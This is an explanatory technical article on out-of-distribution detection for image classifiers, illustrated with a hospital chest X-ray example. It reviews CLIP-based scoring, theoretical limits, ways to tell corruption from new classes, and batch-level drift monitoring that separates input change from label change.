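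Suppose a model of this kind gives an X-ray of a collapsed lung a cosine of 0.24 with "pneumonia", 0.22 with "pleural effusion" and 0.23 with "no finding". Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the output appears to favor pneumonia fairly strongly. If the engineers add the phrase "collapsed lung" and its cosine is 0.27, the three known classes together get only 7% of the probability. The known classes' share can therefore serve as a detection score, where a low share suggests that the image belongs to none of them.

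Fort and colleagues showed that CLIP can detect unfamiliar images better when it is also given names for what they show. With only the names of CIFAR-100's classes, CLIP detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.695. Adding the names of CIFAR-10's classes raised the AUROC to 0.947. For images of house numbers, adding the word "number" raised it from 0.931 to 0.997.

This method requires someone to know what the outliers are called. In medicine, a radiologist can meet much of this requirement by listing diseases that the classifier was not taught. But the model must also connect each name with how the disease looks in an X-ray, and the CXR-LT challenge on unseen chest findings showed that this is difficult.

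When nobody can name the outliers, NegLabel chooses other words from a large dictionary database, picking those least similar in meaning to the known class names. *COOkeD* compares NegLabel with the method that uses only the known names, on several kinds of image. The table gives the AUROC for one version of CLIP.

| Familiar images | Distant outliers, known names only | New related classes, known names only | New related classes, with other words | New related classes, with trained classifiers |
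|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Satellite images | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Textures | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

New related classes were harder to detect than distant outliers on every dataset. They were hardest to detect on textures, where none of the existing CLIP methods in the comparison exceeded 0.70, even with a larger version of the model. CLIP is also much less accurate at naming textures than ordinary objects.

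The other words helped on ImageNet but made detection of new classes worse on the remaining three datasets, perhaps partly because of how NegLabel selects them. A word chosen because it is unlike "striped" and "zigzagged" will probably also be unlike the name of a new kind of texture. A photograph of a cat could match such a word, but an unfamiliar texture would still match the known names best.

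The combination in the last column also uses training images from the task. It averages the class probabilities from CLIP, an ordinary classifier, and a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features, then measures how uncertain the average is. If one model is 90% sure of pneumonia and another is 90% sure of effusion, their average is split about evenly between the two, so it is uncertain even though each model is confident. The combination improved the detection of new classes on all five datasets, and by 17 to 21 percentage points on textures and satellite images. On the full ImageNet, though, SCALE reached 0.81 without using CLIP. The hospital would also have to run two large networks on every image.

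### Hard and soft environments

Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, study when matching images with class names can succeed. Their model works in a series of environments, each with its own images and class names, such as chest X-rays followed by knee X-rays. The detector scores an image by its highest cosine similarity with any class name in the current environment and accepts the image if the score reaches a threshold ℓ. They assume that new images come from the model's other environments.

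The theory depends on the gap between two averages:

gap = average score of familiar images − average score of new images

An environment is "soft" if its gap is at least some chosen margin η, and "hard" if the gap is no larger than η. For soft environments, Sekeh and Wisell prove that

AUROC ≥ η² / (η² + ν)

where ν is the variance of the familiar scores plus the variance of the new ones. If η is 0.05 and both standard deviations are 0.02, the bound is 0.76. For bell-shaped scores with that gap the true AUROC would be 0.96, so the guarantee is cautious, as one would expect from a bound that holds for scores of any distribution.

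They conclude that hard environments cannot be reliably rejected by any threshold that keeps the familiar images. The theorem behind this conclusion uses the fact that a cosine cannot exceed 1. If a share p of the familiar images reaches the threshold ℓ, their average score m can be at most p × 1 + (1 − p) × ℓ. Rearranging this, and doing the same for the new images, whose average is at least m − η, gives

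share of familiar images accepted ≥ (m − ℓ) / (1 − ℓ)

share of new images accepted ≥ (m − η − ℓ) / (1 − ℓ)

With m = 0.30, η = 0.05 and ℓ = 0.20, the detector must accept at least 12.5% of familiar images and at least 6.25% of new ones. These minimums are close, but the actual shares may be far apart. The minimum for new images applies only to thresholds below m − η, which is 0.25 here.

Detection can still be reliable in some environments that count as hard under the theorem. Suppose every familiar image scores 0.30 and every new one scores 0.28. The gap is 0.02, so with η = 0.05 the environment counts as hard, yet a threshold of 0.29 separates the two groups perfectly. If the scores instead follow bell curves around those two values, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, a detector that accepts 95% of familiar images also accepts about 74% of new ones. The gap is the same in both cases,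 so new images are hard to reject when the gap is small compared with the spread of the scores.

If new images match the known names better, on average, than familiar images do, the AUROC can be at most ν / (ν + gap²). With a gap of −0.05 and the same standard deviations as before, the limit is 0.24, so the detector does worse than random guessing.

Sekeh and Wisell also prove that an environment is hard if its images are similar enough to the familiar ones and the familiar images closely match their own names. CLIP meets the second condition poorly before further training, because its cosines between images and their correct names tend to be low. If those cosines average 0.3 and the cosines between familiar and new images average 0.9, their formula guarantees only that new images score at least −0.33 on average, which is a very weak bound.

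Another of their results concerns detectors that keep every class name they have used. An input's score is its highest match with any known name, so adding names can never lower it. A hospital that adds the names of knee conditions to its chest classifier will accept at least as many outliers as before at the same threshold. The extra names in Fort and colleagues' experiment had the opposite effect because they were treated as names of things to reject.

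As a remedy, Sekeh and Wisell propose a score that also compares each image with the class names of an earlier environment, and adds or subtracts the result depending on how similar the two environments are. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it accepts no more outliers than the ordinary score does at an adjusted threshold. But adjusting the threshold may also change how many familiar images the ordinary score accepts, so the proof does not show that the new score detects outliers better. The assumptions limit how new images match the class names in both environments, and the paper does not check them on data.

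These limits all apply to detectors that are given only the names of the familiar classes. The same CLIP model and photographs gave an AUROC of 0.695 with one list of names and 0.947 with a longer one. A new class that is hard to detect with one score can therefore be easy to detect with a score that uses more information.

### Classes the pretrained model has already seen

CIFAR-10's cats and trucks are new to a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, but the network that Fort and colleagues started from had already been trained on ImageNet-21K, which contains labelled pictures of both. CLIP's training images from the web almost certainly include cats and trucks too. Good results on such tests may therefore show that a model can recognise kinds of object from its earlier training and detect that they are missing from the list of classes.

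This is enough for many purposes. A hospital wants its classifier to flag a collapsed lung whether or not some earlier stage of training included examples of one. But the result gives less reason to expect that the model will flag a disease that nobody had described when its training data were collected, such as Covid-19 before the end of 2019.

Fort and colleagues compared two Vision Transformers, one pretrained with class labels and one without, after fine-tuning both to about the same accuracy on CIFAR-100. The AUROC for detecting new classes was 0.931 with labels and 0.888 without. Learning the names of many other classes may have helped, although the two kinds of pretraining also differ in other ways. Both networks beat the earlier record of 0.85, so labels for the new classes were not essential.

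The other experiment used DNA sequences from bacteria. The known classes were ten that scientists discovered before 2011, and the outliers were sixty discovered after 2016. Pretraining used only sequences from the known classes and from a separate group discovered between those dates. The AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.77, and prior exposure to the outlier classes cannot explain the gain, though some of it may come from a change in the network's design.

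A more direct test would be to pretrain two copies of the same network, one on data that excludes a set of classes, and compare how well each detects those classes after the same fine-tuning. For chest X-rays, the engineers would also have to search the unlabelled pretraining images for the excluded disease, since they could include unrecorded cases of, for example, collapsed lung.

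## Can the three kinds be told apart from a single input?

When a detector flags an X-ray, hospital staff learn that something may be wrong with it, but not whether the patient moved, someone uploaded the wrong file, or the patient has a disease the classifier wasn't trained to recognize. Most detectors can't distinguish these cases because they reduce each input to one number.

Suppose two measurements describe an image, x₁ for blur and x₂ for unfamiliar shapes, and ordinary images form a round cloud centred at (0, 0). A blurred picture of a known object lies at (5, 0), and a sharp picture of a new object lies at (0, 5). A detector that scores images by their distance from the centre flags both and gives them the same score of 5, although the two coordinates would separate them easily.

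A different single number, x₁ − x₂, would also separate these two pictures, because it is 5 for the blurred one and −5 for the new object. But it is 0 for a blurred picture of a new object at (5, 5), so that picture would pass as ordinary.

### What one score can miss

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that for practically every score, some distribution of OOD inputs produces exactly the same spread of scores as ordinary inputs do. A detector using that score flags the two kinds of input equally often at every threshold, so its AUROC is 0.5. The proof requires only that, for some share of ordinary inputs, other inputs have the same score.

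The proof changes the inputs without changing their scores. In the example, we can slide every ordinary image around the centre, at a constant distance, until it reaches the right-hand side of the horizontal axis. The round cloud of images then becomes a line. If the cloud was bell-shaped, each image also keeps the same density under the ordinary distribution, so even a detector with a perfect density model of ordinary images would miss the change.

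Jaziri and colleagues extend the result to two different OOD distributions that have the same distribution of scores. They divide the inputs at each score into two groups, A and B. One distribution makes A rarer and the other makes B rarer, while every score stays as common as before. For example, suppose A and B are the upper and lower halves of the cloud, and each contains half of the ordinary images. Halving the weight of A and rescaling leaves one third of the images in A and two thirds in B, and halving the weight of B does the reverse. A detector that uses only distance can't tell these two distributions from each other or from ordinary images.

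The two theorems guarantee only that some confusable distributions exist. Those distributions may never occur in a hospital, so the theorems don't show that a particular score confuses blur with a new disease. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which OOD inputs a detector is meant for, because a score designed for one fully specified distribution can be optimal for that distribution.

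The distributions in the extended theorem also pass as ordinary inputs. In practice, a detector may instead flag both blurred X-rays and X-rays of new diseases without telling them apart. The same argument covers this case if it starts from the distribution of blurred X-rays, because some other distribution must then get the same scores.

The argument also holds when the score consists of several numbers. A 64-by-64-pixel grayscale image has 4,096 values, so many different images can give the same results on fifty measurements. With more measurements, fewer images share the same results, but some still do.

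In experiments, different kinds of outlier overlap on the usual scores. Jaziri and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on five collections: attacked images, mirrored images, images with a black patch, butterflies and handwritten digits. The standard scores separated these from ordinary images with average AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84, but the five collections' scores overlapped heavily. *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* (Oda, 2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57 when three standard scores were used to separate images of new CIFAR-10 classes from images of known classes with altered lighting or colour.

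### A separate score for each kind of shift

Tian and colleagues, who describe OOD inputs by their changes in style and in meaning, derive one score for each. They start from the classifier's last layer, where each logit is a product of three numbers (leaving aside any constant that the layer adds):

logit of class i = ‖f‖ × ‖w_i‖ × cos φ_i

Here ‖f‖ is the length of the input's feature vector, ‖w_i‖ is the length of the weight vector for class i, and φ_i is the angle between the two vectors. The largest logit minus the average logit then measures how far the predicted probabilities are from an even split:

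U = ‖f‖ × (largest ‖w_i‖ cos φ_i − average ‖w_i‖ cos φ_i)

The feature length, outside the brackets, is the score for changes of style, and the part in brackets, which depends on the angles, is the score for new classes. Tian and colleagues expect altered images to activate the network more weakly, which shortens their features. They expect the features of images from a new class to point less clearly towards any one known class. The following example uses invented numbers for the hospital's classifier to show how the two scores could work together.

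| X-ray | Logits | Feature length | Angle score | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sharp, pneumonia | 8, 1, 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| blurred, pneumonia | 4, 0.5, 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| sharp, collapsed lung | 5.5, 3.5, 0 | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

U alone does not distinguish the blurred X-ray from the collapsed lung, but the length and the angle score do, because the blurred image has short features and the collapsed lung has features with an unclear direction.

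Real inputs need not behave this way. The derivation doesn't rule out blur turning the features towards another class, or a new class producing short features. BootOOD, which trains on mixtures of known classes, relies on new classes having shorter features. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) note in *Expecting The Unexpected* that attacked images, which still belong to known classes, may have unusually long features.

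Tian and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with two small extra layers, meant to make both the length and the angles more sensitive to change. The table gives the AUROC of each score against ordinary images.

| Score | New classes (CIFAR-100) | Corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C) | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| angle | 0.913 | 0.738 | 0.984 |
| length | 0.891 | 0.768 | 0.994 |
| both, as U | 0.923 | 0.780 | 0.995 |

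Each score did slightly better on the shift it was designed for, but both responded to both shifts. In a network without the extra layers, the angle score responded more strongly than the length score even to motion blur. The difference between the scores was clearest when CIFAR-100 was the familiar collection, where the angle score reached 0.797 on new classes and the length score reached 0.607. That test had no corrupted images for comparison.

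Tian and colleagues acknowledge on their project page, *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Calibration*, that the two scores can rise and fall together. Even if both scores react to every kind of input, they could still separate the kinds if blur mainly shortened the feature vectors and novelty mainly changed their direction. An AUROC measured against ordinary images can't show whether blur and novelty differ in this way.

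Distance from the training data might also indicate the kind of change, with corrupted images nearby and new classes further out. Lee, Ahn and Choe (2025) explore this in *HYBOOD* with a density model joined to a simple classifier. They trained it on handwritten digits and compared the log densities of clean digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing.

The order of the clean digits, corrupted digits and clothing depended on the type of corruption. With mild changes, such as rescaling, the corrupted digits and the clothing lay on opposite sides of the clean digits. With fog, impulse noise or stripes, the corrupted digits lay further from the clean digits than the clothing did. A rule that treated moderate distance as corruption and large distance as novelty would therefore label a foggy digit as a new class.

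In the experiment on digits, the clothing images were clearly separate from the other groups. In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10, the groups separated only partly, even though the new classes were house numbers, which differ greatly from the training images. Clothing also differs greatly from digits, so neither experiment includes a case like the collapsed lung.

### Many scores at once

Guille-Escuret and colleagues compared 17 existing scores on five kinds of shift from ImageNet. Their benchmark, BROAD, contains new classes, corruptions, adversarial attacks, computer-generated images and photographs that show at least two known classes. The corruptions are blur, noise, snow and brightness at the highest severity. The table gives the AUROC of selected scores with a Vision Transformer.

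| Score | New classes | Corruptions | Attacks | Generated images | Several known classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| softmax | 0.906 | 0.786 | 0.585 | 0.648 | 0.719 | 0.729 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.974 | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis, average of all layers | 0.892 | 0.956 | 0.856 | 0.725 | 0.261 | 0.738 |
| mixture of eight scores | 0.950 | 0.928 | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.733 | 0.844 |

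Averaging the Mahalanobis distances over all layers gave the best result on corruptions. The same score did far worse than chance on photographs with several known classes, because they usually scored as more typical than ordinary ImageNet photographs. A control set of similar photographs with only one of the chosen classes was nearly impossible to detect. The extra classes therefore seem to explain most of the effect, rather than some other difference between the collections.

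The two Mahalanobis scores could help to tell the kinds apart, because the last-layer version reacts more to new classes and the averaged version more to corruptions. An image with an extreme averaged score but only a moderately unusual last-layer score might therefore be corrupted. With a ResNet-50, however, both versions reacted more strongly to corruptions, so a rule learned on one network may fail on another. Averages over whole collections also can't show how often such a rule would be right about a single image.

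Guille-Escuret and colleagues combine the scores for a different purpose, to miss fewer kinds of outlier. They compute eight scores for each held-out ImageNet image that the classifier labels correctly, and fit a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions to the resulting lists of scores. A new image is suspicious if the mixture has a low density at its list of scores. Fitting the mixture requires no outliers.

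The mixture can detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose two scores have a correlation of 0.9, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An input that scores 1.5 on one and −1.5 on the other is ordinary on each, but its squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre is 45, compared with about 2.4 for an input that scores 1.5 on both.

The mixture also treats unusually low values as suspicious, which may be why it did well on photographs with several known classes even though one of its eight scores ranked them the wrong way round. It had the highest average of any method, at 0.844 compared with 0.776 for the best single score, but on new classes, corruptions and attacks, at least one single score did better.

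Computing all eight scores with a ResNet-50 can take almost 14 times as much computation as running the classifier once. A version with five scores that are faster to compute adds 19% to 25% to the computation and still averaged 0.827 with the Vision Transformer. In both versions, the mixture detects more kinds of outlier, but its final output is a single density, which doesn't identify the kind.

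With the Vision Transformer, new classes were the easiest kind of input to detect for most scores, although new classes that resemble familiar ones are usually the hardest. BROAD's choice of images probably explains much of this. Its new classes come from iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O, none of which is among OpenOOD's near sets for ImageNet. iNaturalist and OpenImage-O also come from different sources than ImageNet, which may make them easier to detect. BROAD has no group like NINCO's fur seals, which the best detector in NINCO's tests almost always accepted.

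The results also depend on the network. With the ResNet-50 and the same images, the best single score reached only 0.816 on new classes but 0.914 on corruptions.

### Comparing an image with its restored versions

Jaziri and colleagues try to name the kind of outlier as well as detect it. They argue that different kinds show up in different places. An attack hardly changes the pixels but greatly changes the features, while a few black pixels are obvious in the image but may barely affect the features. Their method, DISC, measures each input in many ways with the help of a diffusion model trained on ordinary images:

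1. DISC adds noise to the image, at ten levels for ImageNet and twenty for CIFAR-10.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise at each level. It has practised only on ordinary images, so it tends to restore other images less faithfully.
3. DISC compares the images before and after restoration. It measures the average difference between pixels, the change in local structure, and the difference in the features of a separate network, which approximates how different two images look to a person. It also compares their textures and levels of detail, and checks how stable the model's inner response is to small changes.
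4. The results from all levels form one long list of numbers.

A little noise hides only fine detail, so the comparison mainly tests texture. Heavy noise leaves only the coarse layout, and the model has to fill in the rest from what it learned about ordinary images.

Jaziri and colleagues trained a small network to classify outliers, using labelled lists from five collections, and then used it to predict which collection new images came from. They did the same with the standard scores, one at a time and all together. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time if the five collections are equally large.

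| Input to the small network | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| best standard score | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| all standard scores together | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| pixel differences from the diffusion model | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| DISC | 0.71 | 0.62 |

On CIFAR-10, the standard scores used together did as well as DISC. The improvement over any single score therefore came from using several scores at once, and the diffusion model added nothing measurable.

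DISC was far ahead on ImageNet, but the comparison may favour it. Jaziri and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, much smaller than the usual 224 by 224 for a ResNet-50. If the classifier behind the standard scores also received the small images, its features may have been poor. The softmax score had an average AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. In BROAD, which used different outliers, the same score with a ResNet-50 reached 0.67 on new classes and 0.87 on corruptions.

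DISC's accuracy on ImageNet is also uncertain, because the appendix lists values from 0.61 to 0.72 for what appears to be the same measurement. Even the lowest is well above 0.34.

A larger problem is that DISC's accuracy doesn't show that it can separate corruption from novelty. The network had to name which of five outlier collections for ImageNet an input came from: ImageNet-A (difficult photographs of known classes), ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs), ImageNet-O (new classes), the small photographs of CIFAR-10, or handwritten digits. A method that always recognised the CIFAR-10 photographs and the digits, and guessed among the other three collections, would be right 60% of the time, and DISC was right 62% of the time.

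DISC's results at separating unusual inputs from ordinary images suggest that ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-O were difficult. Its AUROC was 0.607 for ImageNet-A, 0.557 for ImageNet-C and 0.658 for ImageNet-O, compared with 0.989 for digits and 0.801 for CIFAR-10. A version of the Mahalanobis score did slightly better on ImageNet-O, at 0.690. ImageNet-O was the only collection of new classes in this test that resembled ordinary ImageNet photographs at all closely. In the CIFAR-10 test, no new class was as similar to the ordinary images as dogs are to cats.

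The small network may have learned to recognise the collections instead of the kinds, as Lee and Kang's detectors did with their outlier sets. For example, CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 pixels wide, so enlarging them to 64 pixels makes them smooth. A single texture measure separated them from ImageNet with an AUROC of 0.956, but smoothness doesn't indicate whether a picture shows a new class. A better test would be to train the network on fog and butterflies, then check whether it labels noise as corruption and beetles as a new class.

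Jaziri and colleagues did one test without labelled training examples. They divided the lists into five groups by similarity and matched each group to the collection that fitted it best. On ImageNet, the accuracy was 0.48, compared with 0.23 for the standard scores combined. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.51, compared with 0.49. The ImageNet result shows that grouping the lists without labels can recover information about an image's origin, but not whether the groups formed because of the class or the recording.

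Using different kinds of measurement helped more than using many noise levels. On ImageNet, structure alone gave an accuracy of 0.50 across all noise levels, and adding the other measurements raised it to 0.62. All the measurements together gave 0.57 at the best single noise level and only 0.61 across all levels. Leaving out any one group of measurements lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points, so the groups overlap considerably. A hospital with limited computing power could probably use fewer noise levels without losing much accuracy.

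More fundamentally, identifying a kind this way requires examples of it. The hospital can collect blurred X-rays and unrelated photographs, but not X-rays of a disease it has never encountered. It could try to find new diseases by elimination, treating an X-ray as possibly showing one if a detector flags it and separate checks find neither corruption nor unrelated content.

Suppose 1,000 images consist of 950 ordinary X-rays, 30 blurred ones, 10 unrelated images and 10 X-rays of a new disease, and the separate checks identify all the blurred and unrelated images without mistakes. If the detector flags 5% of the ordinary X-rays and 40% of those showing the new disease, the remaining flags are about 48 ordinary X-rays and four that show the new disease, or about one in thirteen. Identifying the blurred and unrelated images removes some false alarms, but it doesn't make a new disease easier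 to tell from an unusual case of a known one.

### Sorting by type of uncertainty

Splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts might sort the inputs without any examples of new diseases. Blur destroys evidence that would favour one class over another, so it should raise aleatoric uncertainty. A new disease should raise epistemic uncertainty, because the network was not trained on anything like it.

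Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, give a rule for each part:

aleatoric uncertainty is high if −Σ_i p_i log p_i > δ_a

epistemic uncertainty is high if max_i q_i(x) < δ_e

Here p_i is the predicted probability of class i, and q_i(x) is the density of class i's training data at the input x. The thresholds δ_a and δ_e are set using ordinary data. The first rule responds when the classifier is unsure which class fits, and the second responds when the input is far from all the classes. Kaur and colleagues flag an input if either part is high, so they use the split to catch more outliers, not to tell which kind each one is.

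In the example with two crescent-shaped classes, the two parts separate the clusters of outliers by position. The softmax score missed the distant cluster, and the Mahalanobis distance caught only that one. Kaur and colleagues also tried a second score of each type. The aleatoric one measures disagreement among the labels of an input's nearest neighbours. The epistemic one measures how poorly the main directions of variation in each class describe the input, and it also detects the cluster that lies outside each class but within the overall spread. The first pair of scores caught 62.73% of the outliers, and the second pair caught 95.91%. Two scores for the same type of uncertainty can therefore catch very different sets of outliers.

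Photographs from new classes are not clear-cut cases of epistemic uncertainty. Kaur and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks on their photographs of seas, roads, bees and butterflies, which resemble classes the networks were trained on. The table gives the share of these photographs detected with a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images.

| Network | Softmax (aleatoric) | Mahalanobis (epistemic) | Combined detector |
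|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 38.2% | 38.4% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 36.4% | 21.1% | 48.3% |
| DenseNet | 34.1% | 20.3% | 32.1% |

The Mahalanobis score was level with the softmax score on one network and well behind on the other two. It should have been clearly ahead if new classes mainly raised epistemic uncertainty. On the two ResNets, the combined detector caught more than either score alone, which suggests that some of these photographs cause doubt between classes while others lie far from every class. But the combined detector also uses other scores, and Kaur and colleagues set its weights with a small sample of outliers.

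Corruptions also can't all be assigned to one kind of uncertainty, aleatoric or epistemic. In *HYBOOD*, Lee and colleagues ranked 16 versions of the handwritten digits by two measures. They treat an image's complexity as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty, and the distance between clean and corrupted images inside the density model as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Fog came first for complexity but fifth for distance, while impulse noise came first for distance but ninth for complexity.

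The table shows where different images could fall for the hospital's classifier.

| | Close to the training data | Far from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| One class clearly favoured | a typical pneumonia; a slightly blurred pneumonia; a small collapsed lung labelled "no finding" | a cat that the classifier confidently labels as pneumonia; a heavily corrupted X-ray labelled "no finding" |
| Doubt between classes | a patient with both pneumonia and effusion; a pneumonia blurred enough to resemble effusion; a new disease that resembles both | a cat that fits no class; a very noisy X-ray; a new disease with a striking appearance |

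An unrelated image is likely to fall in the right-hand column if the features still capture how it differs, but corrupted and novel X-rays can fall in any of the four cells. If the hospital treated doubt between classes as a sign of blur, it might retake a sharp X-ray of a new disease that resembles both pneumonia and effusion. The classifier would be just as unsure about the second X-ray, and the patient would have received an extra dose of radiation.

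## What can labels, batches and outside information add?

DISC and similar methods use only a single image. A hospital can also compare this month's X-rays with last year's, and it often learns its patients' diagnoses later. It can also check the X-ray machine or ask a radiologist.

### What a group of X-rays can show

Suppose a failing machine blurs every X-ray slightly and raises a blur score by 0.5 standard deviations. On single images, the score has an AUROC of only 0.64. But averaging many scores largely cancels the random differences between patients. The average over 100 X-rays has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single score, so the same shift is five standard deviations of the average, which would almost never happen by chance.

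The gain is much smaller when few images have changed. If a new disease also raises a score by 0.5 but affects one patient in a hundred, the average moves by only 0.005. The hospital would need a million X-rays for that shift to equal five standard deviations of the average. Averages are therefore much better at detecting a faulty machine than a rare disease or a few photographs of cats.

A batch can differ from the training data even if no image in it is unusual. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated this with photographs of the retina by drawing new batches from only one subgroup of the original collection. They trained a network to tell the original photographs from the new ones, using 1,000 of each, then tested whether it beat chance on further photographs. When the new batch showed only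 patients with additional illnesses, the test detected the change in 36% of trials with 10 further photographs and in all trials with 100. Detecting a change in image quality took 500 photographs. The test detected a change in the patients' sex, which people can't see in such photographs, only when Koch and colleagues used 30,000 training images, and then in 79% of trials.

Larger batches also help with patient records. *AEGIS*, a monitoring system for medical AI, used 34 measurements per patient to tell whether a batch came from the original hospital or another one. Its AUROC was 0.82 with batches of 25 patients and 1.00 with batches of 100 or more.

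Batch tests let engineers fix the false alarm rate in advance, but they require waiting for enough inputs, for example 50 in *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025). In the test from *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the difference needed for an alarm is proportional to 1/√T for a batch of T inputs, so quadrupling the batch size halves it. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest also using batches to estimate the share of OOD inputs, since the best threshold depends on that share and it can't be estimated from a single input.

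### Naming the change without labels

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for detecting a change and identifying whether it is in how common the diseases are or in how the images look. The method first compares the classifier's outputs and the features of a general-purpose network between old and new images. If either differs, it estimates the new disease frequencies from the outputs and resamples the old images to match. For example, if pneumonia seems to have risen from 10% to 20% of patients, the method resamples the old images so that 20% show pneumonia. If the features then no longer differ, the change in frequency explains the difference. Otherwise, the images themselves have changed.

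With 500 images, the method correctly identified changes in disease frequency 85% of the time and changes of scanner or image source 89% of the time, averaged over several collections. It needed 1,000 images to identify mixtures of the two 85% of the time. It has no category for new diseases. If many patients had collapsed lungs, for example, no mixture of the old X-rays would match the new ones, so the method would probably report a change in the images' appearance.

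A new disease that spreads quickly can noticeably change a batch of inputs. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* examined 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a hospital system in Ontario before and after Covid-19 emerged. The study found that monitoring the data can detect a change that the classifier's overall performance does not reveal, according to Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. But the pandemic also changed which patients came to hospital, so an alarm alone could not identify the disease as the cause.

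An alarm also doesn't prove that the classifier is making more mistakes. Badea and colleagues tested two chest X-ray classifiers on 30 kinds and degrees of image alteration. A batch test on the features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and one on the logits in 52%. In a separate experiment, they shifted the features only in directions that the classifier's last layer ignores. The predictions stayed the same, but the feature test raised an alarm every time. The hospital needs labels to learn whether accuracy has fallen. These may arrive late, so *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, recommends monitoring indirect signs and periodically retesting the model on new patients.

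### Separating changed inputs from changed labels

Labels can also reveal changes that don't show up in the images. If doctors revise the criteria for pneumonia, the same X-rays get different labels. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls a change in P(Y | X) real drift and a change in P(X) virtual drift. Label-free detectors can't find real drift when the inputs stay the same, as *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out.

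Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, measures the two changes separately. Oda mixes equal numbers of examples from an old and a new batch and trains two small networks to guess which batch each example came from. An "image network" receives only the features X. A "label network" receives the features and the label Y. With Z for the batch, the method rests on an identity from information theory:

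I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The left side is the information that an input and its label together carry about the batch. The first term on the right is the part that the input carries alone, and the second is what the label adds once the input is known. Each network's loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct batch, which is 1 bit for pure guessing. The estimates are then

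input change = 1 − loss of the image network

link change = loss of the image network − loss of the label network

In one batch, handwritten digits are rotated by 90° and keep their labels. The image network can usually recognise a rotated digit, and the label adds no further information, since a rotated 4 is still a 4. In another batch, the digits are upright, but annotators have started to call every 0 a 1, every 1 a 2 and every 2 a 0. The images haven't changed, so the image network can do no better than chance. But a picture of a 0 with the label 1 must be new. If all ten digits are equally common, the label network can classify about 30% of the examples with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest, for an average loss of 0.7 bits. The table shows the ideal results, except that the input change for the rotated digits comes from Oda's experiment.

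| New batch | Image network's loss | Label network's loss | Input change | Link change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rotated, same labels | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0 |
| upright, three labels exchanged | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

When the labels have no random errors and the images stay the same, the link change equals the share of examples with a new label. In Oda's experiments, it stayed between −0.013 and 0.012 for all rotations up to 90°. For relabelled batches, it tended to come out too low because small networks don't learn the difference perfectly. With a pretrained Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100, relabelling 20%, 50% and 100% of the images gave link changes of 0.149, 0.371 and 0.780. The Mahalanobis score rose with rotation but did not respond to relabelling.

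Counting the old classifier's mistakes would not distinguish the two cases, because a classifier trained on upright digits also fails on rotated ones. Oda tried a related method that trains one classifier per batch and swaps them. The method's score rose from 0.02 to 0.80 as the rotation increased, even though the labels were still correct.

The two changes can't add up to more than 1 bit, so a large input change can hide a change in the labels. In the rotated batch, the change in the link between inputs and labels can be at most 0.16 bits. If a hospital replaces its X-ray machine and the image network can tell every new image from the old ones, the input change takes up the whole bit, and revised criteria for pneumonia would go unnoticed. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) therefore built a monitor that reports "incomparable" when the input change exceeds 0.9 bits.

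Oda ran this monitor ten times on each of four kinds of simulated data stream. It raised no false alarms, missed no changes and classified each change correctly, although with only 40 runs the true error rate could still be as high as about 9%. It needed 500 to 1,650 examples to react to a change. Oda's version of a competing monitor, WATCH, reacted to strong changes within about 100 examples but missed three of five weaker ones. When labels arrived 2,000 examples late, Oda's monitor took 2,000 examples longer to detect link changes (3,300 instead of 1,300), but no longer to detect input changes.

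### New classes against altered colours

Oda also used the link change to separate new classes from known classes with altered lighting or colour. The known images came from five CIFAR-10 classes, and half of each novel batch came from the other five, labelled "other". The softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores separated novel batches from ordinary ones with AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00. They reached only 0.50 to 0.57 between novel and colour-shifted batches, as mentioned earlier, while the link change reached 0.99. In the same comparison on CIFAR-100, with larger pretrained networks, the three scores reached 0.65 to 0.68 and the link change reached 0.98.

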